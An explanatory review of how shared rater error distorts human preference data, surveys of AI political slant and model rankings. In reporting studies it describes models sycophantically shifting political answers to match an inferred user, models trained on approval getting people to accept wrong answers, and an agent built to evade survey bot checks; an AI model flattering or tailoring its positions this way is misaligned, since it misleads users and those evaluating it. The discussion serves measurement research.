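Real people who get help from a chatbot are much more common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 percent of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45 percent of their Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have been using a chatbot, but some answers included phrases such as "I don't experience confusion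 in the same way humans do". The paper also cites a study in which up to 24 percent of crowdworkers used language models after researchers had asked them not to. Such requests and blocks on pasting reduce the practice but don't end it.

AI-written answers can also change a survey's result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. But some of the removed answers may have been sincere, since people who use AI to complete surveys probably see little wrong with it.

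People as well as bots give poor answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the fee. Such raters would have to rely on surface cues, which can produce shared error.

Cost currently protects panels from the best fake respondents. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' checks built an agent that evaded them, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That loss would deter people who want the fee, but it might not deter someone trying to change the result.

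These studies covered surveys and other online tasks, so their percentages may not apply to preference ratings. Clicking on the better of two short answers takes little effort, so raters have less reason to ask a chatbot. They are probably more tempted to when the answers are long and technical or when they have to explain their choice in writing.

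## Whether raters of AI outputs make the same mistakes

Raters who work independently can still make the same mistakes, but researchers can detect them only by comparing the ratings with correct answers. For example, if raters accept a summary that contradicts its source, anyone can find the error by reading the source. Few rating datasets allow such a check, because most record only what people preferred.

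### Errors that someone can check

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2024) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then studied how people scored the answers and marked errors in them. People noticed fewer factual errors when the wording was assertive. Their overall preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but did not reflect factual accuracy enough.

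*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This is weaker evidence of error, because an answer can agree with the user and be right. Wen and colleagues reported that people were more likely to approve a model's wrong answers after it had been trained on human approval, which is harder to explain as taste.

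A newer test uses document summaries, which are faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Most test collections record a single human verdict per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people base this verdict on their overall impression and accept a summary if most of it is right.

The collections had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models check each sentence against the source. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence gets a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their verdicts should match the minimum better than the mean.

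In two of the four collections, human verdicts correlated more strongly with the mean of a model's verdicts than with the result of the strict rule, for all five models. In HaluEval, the largest collection, the most accurate model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the human verdicts when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule. In the other two collections, the mean correlated more strongly for three of the five models.

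These correlations could be misleading because one false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the mean. Summaries in the DiverSumm collection average about 8.5 sentences, so a model that wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten would flag at least one sentence in about 59 percent of fully faithful summaries of that length. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore calculated how often a model could err before the comparison became unreliable. They had an annotator label 492 sentences, and all five models' error rates were within the limit.

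They also checked for errors more directly. They picked out summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence, and an annotator compared a sample of the flagged sentences with the source.

| Collection | Human-approved summaries flagged by all five models (%) | Flagged sentences the annotator found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2 | 10 of 13 |
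| AggreFact-Other | 40 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14 | 24 of 27 |

If the same confirmation rates apply to whole summaries, about 30% of approved summaries in AggreFact-Other contain a real error, compared with less than 2% in AggreFact-CNN. Raters' mistakes evidently depend a lot on the material. The true rates could be higher, because this count leaves out any error that even one model missed. But some of the counted errors, especially in HaluEval, are stray website text in the summaries, which a sensible reader might ignore.

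The mistakes all make flawed summaries look better. A lenient rule changes the verdict on a summary with a single false sentence from unfaithful to faithful, but doesn't affect the verdict on a fully faithful summary. The error is therefore correlated with the trait being measured, as with false denials of drug use, which only users can make. The data don't show how many raters made the same mistake on the same summary, because each summary has only one verdict. But if raters generally accept summaries that are mostly right, a panel of a hundred will accept them too.

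### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain one false sentence among several true ones. On one panel, all three raters accept any summary that is mostly right. On another, three raters check every sentence, but each misjudges a random tenth of the summaries.

| Panel | Two raters agree (%) | One rater is right (%) | Majority is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts summaries that are mostly right | 100 | 70 | 70 |
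| Checks every sentence, with random slips | 82 | 90 | 97 |

A developer who picked the panel with higher agreement would get the less accurate one. Worse, a developer who dropped raters for disagreeing with the majority might remove the only person on a lenient panel who was checking every sentence.

When a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, low agreement limits how accurate raters can be on average. Whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 18 percent of summaries, their average error rate must be at least 9 percent. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two raters who always agree could be right every time or wrong every time.

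The same problem affects automatic fact-checkers, which developers often rank by how well they agree with human verdicts. Zhang, Feng and Zhou point out that if people mistakenly give partial credit, a program that makes the same mistake can outrank one that applies the strict rule correctly.

### Whether length and flattery win votes

Most preference ratings have no correct answer to check against, but researchers can still test whether raters respond to something that should make no difference. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had returning participants talk to four models arranged side by side in random order, so a model's position on the screen was unrelated to its quality. Participants ranked the model in the last position best 28.6 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

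This is a shared error that taste can't explain. It is also small, and the random order kept it from favouring any one model.

Length had a larger effect. When people chose between four opening answers, each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Opening answers from the unmodified model averaged 306 characters, so 100 more is an increase of about a third. If four answers were otherwise equally attractive and one was 100 characters longer, people would choose it 34 percent of the time (1.57/4.57) instead of 25 percent.

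After longer conversations, participants ranked the models again. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score the conversations for several traits, then estimated how each trait affected a model's odds of being ranked best while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the model's answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery) | 1.18 |
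| Length, per 100 characters | 1.15 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend) | 1.12 |
| Opinionatedness | 1.07 |

People evidently reward some flattery, but they reward useful detail more. The estimates don't prove that flattery caused the higher rankings, since a model might become more agreeable in conversations that are already going well. The trait scores are uncertain too. The AI grader gave very similar scores on repeated runs, but it could be consistently wrong about what counts as flattery.

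On the preference view, none of this is a mistake. The case for calling it an error is strongest when flattery changes raters' judgement of something else, such as whether the advice is sound. *PRISM-X* has no answer key that could show whether this happens.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such features more carefully in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or sycophancy, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each of five features, people compared 100 pairs of answers. Each pair received three judgements, and the majority decided the result.

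People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so people could still have a modest preference for or against sycophantic answers. But they showed no sign of the AI judges' strong preference.

Outputs with more of the other features also tended to get slightly fewer human votes (mean correlation −0.12) but higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). This counts against the idea that raters are generally misled by surface features.

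Lists seem to be an exception. The models strongly preferred answers laid out as lists, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs, so people must have preferred lists too. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data and found that when only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The structured answers may also have had better content, so layout may not explain all of that preference.

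The two studies might differ on flattery because the participants themselves were flattered in only one of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Their raters read an answer that flattered someone else and had been rewritten to exaggerate the flattery. In *PRISM-X*, people discussed their own values and feelings, and the models agreed with them.

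Neither study tested this explanation. If it is correct, annotators who judge other people's conversations should be less swayed by flattery than users who rate their own. A developer could then find little sycophancy bias in a hired panel's ratings even if the ratings users submit through the feedback button are biased.

### When the same person gives two answers

Asking the same person twice is another way to find error without an answer key. In *PRISM-X*, people rated and ranked the models after each conversation, and the two methods gave the same favourite in only 68.8 percent of trials. Such inconsistency would normally count as random error, which averaging reduces, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it can also push the average in one direction.

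Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. For PluriHarms, 100 people in the United States scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 on how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer them. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9 percent of pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

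Both percentages depend heavily on which pairs are included. For PRISM, the main figure comes from 683 pairs. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold with a much larger pool and reports that 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. The larger pool may include different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater has good reason to score differently.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, and its 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered four of these pairs different enough to deserve different scores. In one of the four, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks about pupils' personal details. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater agreed with the researchers about which prompt was worse and scored it more than 15 points higher. Those raters were doing what they should, and if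 these cases are not counted as inconsistent, the inconsistent share falls from 35.7 to about 20 percent.

Exact repeats are even rarer. In 44 cases in PRISM, a person scored the same answer from the same model more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and that in 14 the person had formed an opinion on the spot.

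These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the differences in score may also be reasonable, since PRISM participants often saw several answers at once and might give the same greeting a lower score next to a better answer.

The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are more useful, because they help separate random error from shared error.

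| Subject of both prompts | Raters | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Finding flaws in software | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2 |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2 |

On the software prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and the two means are almost equal. A similar share did so on the reactor prompts, but the mean fell by 15 points. If the two reactor prompts mean the same thing, the wording caused an error that averaging over 91 people did not remove.

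However, only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The first reactor prompt is about how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second is about how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A reader could reasonably find the first more dangerous.

### Whether inconsistent raters are biased

The main evidence for bias uses a different measure of consistency, which does not require repeated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

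inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the rater's scores

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so inconsistency does not average out.

But random answering could create a gap like this even if nobody is more permissive. Suppose a rater's considered scores average M, but the rater answers a share q of prompts at random, with the random scores averaging 50. Then

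average score = (1 − q) × M + q × 50 = M − q × (M − 50)

If M is 70 and the rater guesses on a quarter of the prompts, the average falls to 65. Adding more raters who guess equally often leaves it at 65, even if they guess independently. Random error cancels only if it is centred on the right score. Guesses on a bounded scale are centred near the middle, so they make harmful prompts look milder and harmless ones look worse.

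Guessing would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If M is 70, the less consistent half would need to guess on 66 percentage points more of the prompts than the other half. Even if one half always guessed and the other never did, M would have to be at least 63 for guessing to explain the whole gap.

The published averages suggest that M may be too low for this. The 14 prompts in the seven pairs have a mean harm score of about 55. If the mean for all 150 prompts were the same, the two halves would average about 62 and 49. Guesses centred on 50 can't pull an average from above 50 to below it. Fourteen prompts are too few to be sure, but most raters also had ratios below 1, whereas pure guessing would give about 1. Random answering therefore probably explains at most part of the gap.

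Comparing the two groups on mild prompts would help separate the explanations. The less consistent raters should score these prompts higher than the others do if they are guessing, and lower if they are more permissive.

The ratio itself can also make a lenient standard look like inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that range from harmless to harmful, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose five prompts about fraud range from mild to severe, and five about careers are all harmless.

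| Rater | Scores on fraud | Scores on careers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 |
| Lenient | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 26 |

Both raters could repeat every score perfectly, yet the strict rater's ratio is zero in both themes and the lenient rater's is well above 1 for fraud. The lenient rater therefore looks inconsistent and permissive, but has only used a different threshold. Different standards could explain at least some of the 13-point gap. If they do, filtering out the "inconsistent" raters would remove a point of view from the panel.

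Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how filtering raters would affect majority verdicts. They repeatedly drew panels of five and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of more consistent raters labelled 17 prompts differently from panels drawn from everyone, and panels of less consistent raters labelled 11 differently.

Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the label on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. The headline figure for this result is 18.6 percent, which seems to include the 11 changes from the other test. Together, the two tests give 28 changes, or 18.7 percent.

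Some labels would probably have changed even if the researchers had removed half the raters at random, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the middle of the harm range, where one or two votes can decide the label. The researchers also had no answer key to check harm labels against, so the changes show that the label depends on who is on the panel, but not which panel is right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can consistently apply the wrong standard, and that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

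Screening raters by background would not solve the problem either. Age, education, politics and similar traits explained very little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Li and colleagues likewise found that raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in harm scores, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent.

One of those features could reflect either error or taste, and it is hard to tell which. Raters gave higher scores to prompts about immediate physical danger than to prompts about psychological or social harm. They might all be overlooking less visible harms, or they might be right that physical danger is usually worse.

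### A hypothesis about working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the state people are in while they rate may be another source of shared error. Someone who has spent hours labelling distressing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This hypothesis is untested, but they offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Much less is known about people who compare ordinary chatbot answers.

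They model a preference as a probability that depends on the rater's state. An answer's share of the votes is then the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each state occurs. Suppose 45 percent of raters normally prefer a comforting answer to a more accurate one, but 65 percent do after a distressing shift. If raters make 30 percent of their judgements after such a shift, the comforting answer would get 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 65, or 51 percent of the votes, and win even though most raters normally prefer the accurate one.

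This can happen even if the raters' states are independent, because the stress always pushes votes in the same direction. If a whole team works the same distressing shift, their errors will also be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size. An agreement check could then overstate the ratings' reliability, since people under the same strain may agree more.

Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing the idea. They record the prompt, the answers, the choice and often the time, but rarely what the rater worked on beforehand. A company that moves workers between moderation and preference rating could test it by randomizing the order of tasks and comparing the same person's choices after each kind of work.

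## Surveys about how AI systems behave

A preference rating covers one answer or one pair of answers, but people also want to know how a whole system behaves, for example whether it leans left. Researchers can ask people to judge samples of a system's answers, ask people how an AI system should behave, or give the model itself a questionnaire. All three methods produce averages over thousands of responses, and each can have a different error that averaging doesn't remove.

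### Whether Americans see a political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Respondents compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments, an average of 18 each.

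On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the least in Google's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. In a later run, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, xAI's Grok scored as the most left-leaning of the major models, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of five.

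The researchers also tested whether instructing the models to take a neutral stance would reduce perceived slant. Without this instruction, an Alibaba model had argued that abolishing the death penalty shows that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. With it, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Respondents, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the neutral answers. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to trust and use the models.

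The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Respondents may have noticed that the arguments were fairer, or they may have taken cautious wording as a sign of fairness. Asking people to rate a one-sided answer rewritten in cautious language would help distinguish these explanations.

### What agreement between the parties rules out

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that respondents mistook accurate information for political bias, for two reasons. First, most of their questions involve conflicts between values, so two people can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about keeping it. Second, Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw the slant, which would be surprising if people were only objecting to facts that hurt their own side.

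The first reason is good but incomplete, because an answer about values can still contain factual claims, such as claims about whether executions deter murder. Hall told Harrison that the team plans to test questions with clear factual answers, and that people may see even a just-the-facts tone as biased.

The second reason rules out one kind of error. Suppose people score slant from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right). Let t be an answer's slant by some outside standard, c the error that everyone shares, and h the amount by which each party sees the answer as tilted towards its opponents. Then

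Republicans' average = t + c − h

Democrats' average = t + c + h

If Republicans give an average of −30 and Democrats −10, then h is 10 and t + c is −20. If the answer were neutral and partisan suspicion were the only error, Democrats would have scored it +10, on the right. Both groups placed it on the left, so partisan suspicion isn't the whole explanation.

But the scores cannot show how much of the −20 is slant and how much is shared error. A left-leaning answer judged correctly and a neutral answer that everyone misjudges by 20 points would produce the same two averages. (The calculation also assumes that both parties are equally suspicious. If they aren't, the midpoint moves too.)

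Respondents may share such an error because they have heard that chatbots lean left, and they still know the answers come from AI when the model's name is hidden. They may also share a national idea of the political centre. For example, an answer against the death penalty may look left-wing to Americans but ordinary to people in a country that abolished executions long ago.

Comparisons between companies are safer because raters' general beliefs about chatbots should mostly cancel out. However, a preference for cautious wording would still bias the comparison if some models hedge more than others.

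Whether c is an error depends on the purpose of the survey. Hall argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that contested political questions have "no ground truth", and that perceptions matter because they determine whether Americans will trust AI. For a company that wants trust, perceived slant is itself the quantity to measure, and a score of −20 is a problem whatever the cause.

How balanced an answer seems to respondents is not enough to establish whether it leaves out good arguments or will shift readers' opinions. Respondents may all think an answer is balanced if it omits an argument none of them has heard of. Hall also accepts that truth must sometimes take priority over perceived neutrality. His example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 would not answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm.

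### Measuring approval on both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality using s₁ and s₂, the approval that an answer gets from people on the two sides of an issue, so it doesn't need to locate the political centre. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|.

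The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who each stated their position on four political issues and rated one AI answer on each. The questions were adapted from real Reddit posts, some of them angry or one-sided. Five models answered in their default style, and GPT 5.4 also wrote answers that argued for one side, for the other, or for both. The table shows some of the approval scores, averaged over 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

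| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, presenting both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Balanced answers came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60 percent of the issues. If distrust of AI lowered approval equally on both sides, it would cancel out in the difference s₁ − s₂, so this method would remove one error that a slant rating might keep. The method doesn't detect a falsehood that both sides believe, because both would approve of it.

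Four of the five default models got more approval from liberals, which fits the finding of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Grok was the exception, with nearly equal approval from both sides, though it had seemed the most left-leaning in Hall's later run. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok. They also measured different things, approval here and perceived slant in Hall's run, and an answer can be equally unpopular with both sides and still seem left-wing.

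Participants rated each answer on seven statements, for example that it was fair or that they approved of it. The seven ratings were strongly correlated, so the study's 208,152 ratings, which came from 29,736 readings of an answer, provide less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

On average, participants also rated a balanced answer slightly less fair than one that argued only their own side, though the difference was at most about 2 percent. Perceived fairness seems to depend heavily on whether people agree with the answer, so a large panel of people with the same politics could confidently call a one-sided answer fair.

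Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they perceived as unslanted. But someone who agrees with an answer may both like it and fail to notice its slant. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* controlled the slant of the answers and found that each side preferred its own case to the balanced answer by six points. This preference was small on average but varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer included both sides. One participant gave "There are not two sides of this coin" as the reason for rejecting a balanced answer about school vouchers.

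### What people say they want

People can also say how an AI system should behave without judging any particular answer. Before talking to any model, participants in the PRISM study rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89, and reflecting the participant's own values 54. Participants later rated models' answers, and Chen and colleagues compared 29,347 of these ratings with the priorities participants had stated.

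Chen and colleagues chose a measurable text feature to represent each of seven qualities, such as similarity to the question for helpfulness and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. If stated priorities guide ratings, people who care more about safety should reward cautionary phrases more. Averaged over the seven qualities, the effect was practically zero. A participant for whom a quality was one standard deviation more important gave its text feature 0.09 rating points more weight (standard error 0.08).

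Some features the survey had not asked about mattered more. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation was rated 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while language typical of refusals subtracted 2.1. Together, five such features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven chosen to match the stated priorities.

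The result changed when Chen and colleagues instead scored each model on qualities such as factuality by how other participants had perceived its answers. People who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that others thought were strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, but it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

Models that seemed good in one way usually seemed good in others, so part of this effect could reflect a general impression of quality. After the researchers removed that impression, the effect shrank to 0.29 points but was still clearly above zero.

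Social desirability does not explain the mismatch well. It could have raised the stated importance of factuality and helpfulness, since few people want to say they don't care about the truth. But Chen and colleagues compared each person's priorities with that person's own average, which removes the effect of a habit of calling everything important. If everyone exaggerated the importance of factuality by the same amount, the differences between people would also stay the same. The bias could hide a relationship only if some people exaggerated more than others, or if so many answers were close to 100 that real differences disappeared.

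Participants didn't seem embarrassed about liking long answers. In written comments, at least 24 percent asked for more length or detail at some point, while at least 7 percent asked for less. Both figures are probably too low, because the rules for finding these requests missed most of the indirect ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so their requests helped predict their ratings.

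A better explanation is that the text features were poor measures of what people meant. Cautionary phrases had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought an answer was, but participants found longer answers more factual and informative. Someone who says she values facts and then rates longer answers higher may therefore be consistent, because she takes length as a sign of information. If most raters do the same, padded answers will get higher average ratings even though each rater wants facts.

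People may also not fully understand what influences them, and their preferences change with the task. For example, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the subject was controversial.

Chen and colleagues did not test social desirability directly, but their averages may show a sign of it. Participants rated the importance of an AI system reflecting their values at 54 in the initial survey, but at 67 when explaining why they had chosen an answer. They may have been reluctant to say that they wanted an AI system to share their views. However, about 61 percent of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where a person's own views matter more. Participants could also skip the question when values seemed irrelevant, which would raise the second average.

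Developers who ask the public how their models should behave face the same problem. A survey about broad principles will show that people want helpful, factual answers, but not how long those answers should be. Chen and colleagues suggest asking directly about concrete features such as length, then checking the replies against what people choose.

Hall would go further and base a model's default political stance on the public's reactions to its answers. Large surveys are too expensive to repeat often, so he told Harrison that companies might survey small groups and train AI systems to predict their reactions. He says AI can't yet do this accurately. A system trained this way would also reproduce any error that the surveyed groups share.

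### Questionnaires answered by a model

Researchers can also give a model a political questionnaire and score its answers as they would a person's. Thousands of answers cost little to collect, so the margin of error can be tiny. But asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces only the error from random variation in its answers. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a different wording or a different user.

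Suppose a model chooses the left-leaning option 75 percent of the time when it knows nothing about the user, but 30 percent of the time when the user says he is conservative. A researcher who asks the question 10,000 times without describing the user would report 75 percent, with a margin of error of less than one point. If half the model's users say they are conservative and the rest say nothing about themselves, the true average is 52.5 percent. The estimate is off by 22.5 points, which is about the typical error from sampling five answers given to randomly chosen users.

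Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found shifts of this size. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only what the model was told about the person asking. The table covers 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. It gives the range across models of how often answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

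| Description of the person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 |

Describing the person as an academic who studies AI moved each model's figure by no more than five points. When the researchers asked the models to describe the anonymous person, 94 percent of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. In 75 percent of cases, the models picked the answer that Democrats favour, compared with 87 percent for a progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a conservative Republican.

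Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an anonymous questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. They compare this to how human respondents adjust their answers to an interviewer. Training on human ratings could produce such behaviour if raters reward agreement, but the experiment did not test the cause. The models' explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a model's stated reasons may not match how it produced the answer. A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer in character, though the user would still get a different answer.

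Models that initially leaned further left also moved further right for the conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel consider this a sign of adaptation, but it is weak evidence because there are only six models and each model's shift is calculated from its initial score. Even if the initial scores and the scores for the conservative user were unrelated and equally spread across models, the expected correlation would be about 0.71.

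The same issue limits the slant survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The questions they put to the models were not meant to reveal the user's politics, and Hall leaves the effects of personalisation to future work. So even unbiased respondents would have judged answers that a self-described conservative might never see.

Some models decline to answer questions, which is a form of nonresponse. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions. If a model mostly refuses the questions on which it leans furthest, a score based on its other answers will make it look more neutral than it is.

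A model's answers still share a leaning when it is asked to play many different people. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer as 5,441 imaginary Americans, with traits such as age, race and party drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The models chose socially approved answers, such as more government help with health insurance, more often than real respondents did. Drawing a new set of imaginary people barely changed the overall match with the real survey. Most of the differences between the imaginary people's answers came from two political traits, so the sample was much less varied than its size suggests.

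Changing the questions helped more than changing the sample. When Chapala and colleagues used more neutral wording and asked what "this respondent" would think, two of the three models came closer to the real answers. Instructions to be sincere or to reason analytically did not consistently help. Most of the average improvements may not extend to other questions, because the study used only ten.

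It is also hard to tell whether the models were giving socially desirable answers or left-leaning ones, because on all nine questions with a clearly desirable answer, that answer was also more common on the left. Two of these questions, about drug addiction and gender roles, divided left and right only weakly, so a larger set of questions like them would be a better test.

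## What shared error does to model rankings and to training

Developers often only need to know which of two models is better, and a shared error that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison. The amount of error that remains depends on how the models differ, and training on the ratings can increase those differences.

### When the error cancels

Public voting sites usually turn votes into a ranking with the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. It gives every AI model a strength and assumes that the chance that one beats another in a vote depends only on the difference d between their strengths.

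P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = strength of A − strength of B

The difference d is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's expected wins to its expected losses. A difference of 0 gives A half the votes, 0.4 gives it 60 percent and 2.2 gives it 90 percent. Developers usually fit reward models with the same formula, using the rewards of two answers in place of the strengths of two models.

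A bonus for formatting changes d only if one model formats more than the other. If two models are equally good but one formats its answers more heavily, and raters value this at 0.4, that model will win about 60 percent of the votes. Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error, from about 10 points after 100 votes to about one point after 10,000, but the estimate stays near 60 percent.

Now suppose the plainer model is better by 0.2. The formatted model still has a net advantage of 0.2, so the plainer one loses about 55 percent of the votes. Its chance of winning the majority is about one in seven after 100 votes and less than one in a thousand after 1,000.

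If the formatting instead varied at random, with each model formatting more heavily on half of the prompts, the better model would win 65 percent of the votes on one half and about 45 percent on the other. Its overall share would be 54.8 percent, close to the 55.0 percent it would get if nobody cared about formatting. A feature therefore distorts a ranking only if one model consistently has more of it.

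AI models have consistent writing habits. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven systems had written the descriptions, and a simple classifier could identify which system wrote a description from its words alone with 99.5 percent accuracy. Every pair compared two different systems, so any preference raters had for one system's style could not cancel out.

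A program that used only the two descriptions' lengths and the names of the systems predicted people's choices about as well as large models that read the descriptions and watched the video, with scores of 65.8 and 66.8 out of 100. People may still have judged the videos carefully, since a system that describes emotions better should win more often. But a program can evidently score well on this test without checking either description against the video.

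### What votes on compar:IA follow

The largest recent test of formatting is *What Wins a Vote?*, which covers about 137,000 votes on 116 models, cast on compar:IA, the French government's voting site. It adds the two answers' differences in formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that each model's strength is estimated after accounting for those differences.

The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The estimates depend on which other features the researchers included.

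| Feature | Alone (%) | With the other formatting features (%) | With length and language too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0 | +19.0 | +11.0 |
| Headers | +22.3 | +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Lists | +16.8 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Emoji | +8.8 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Code blocks | +4.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Length | – | – | +8.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8 |

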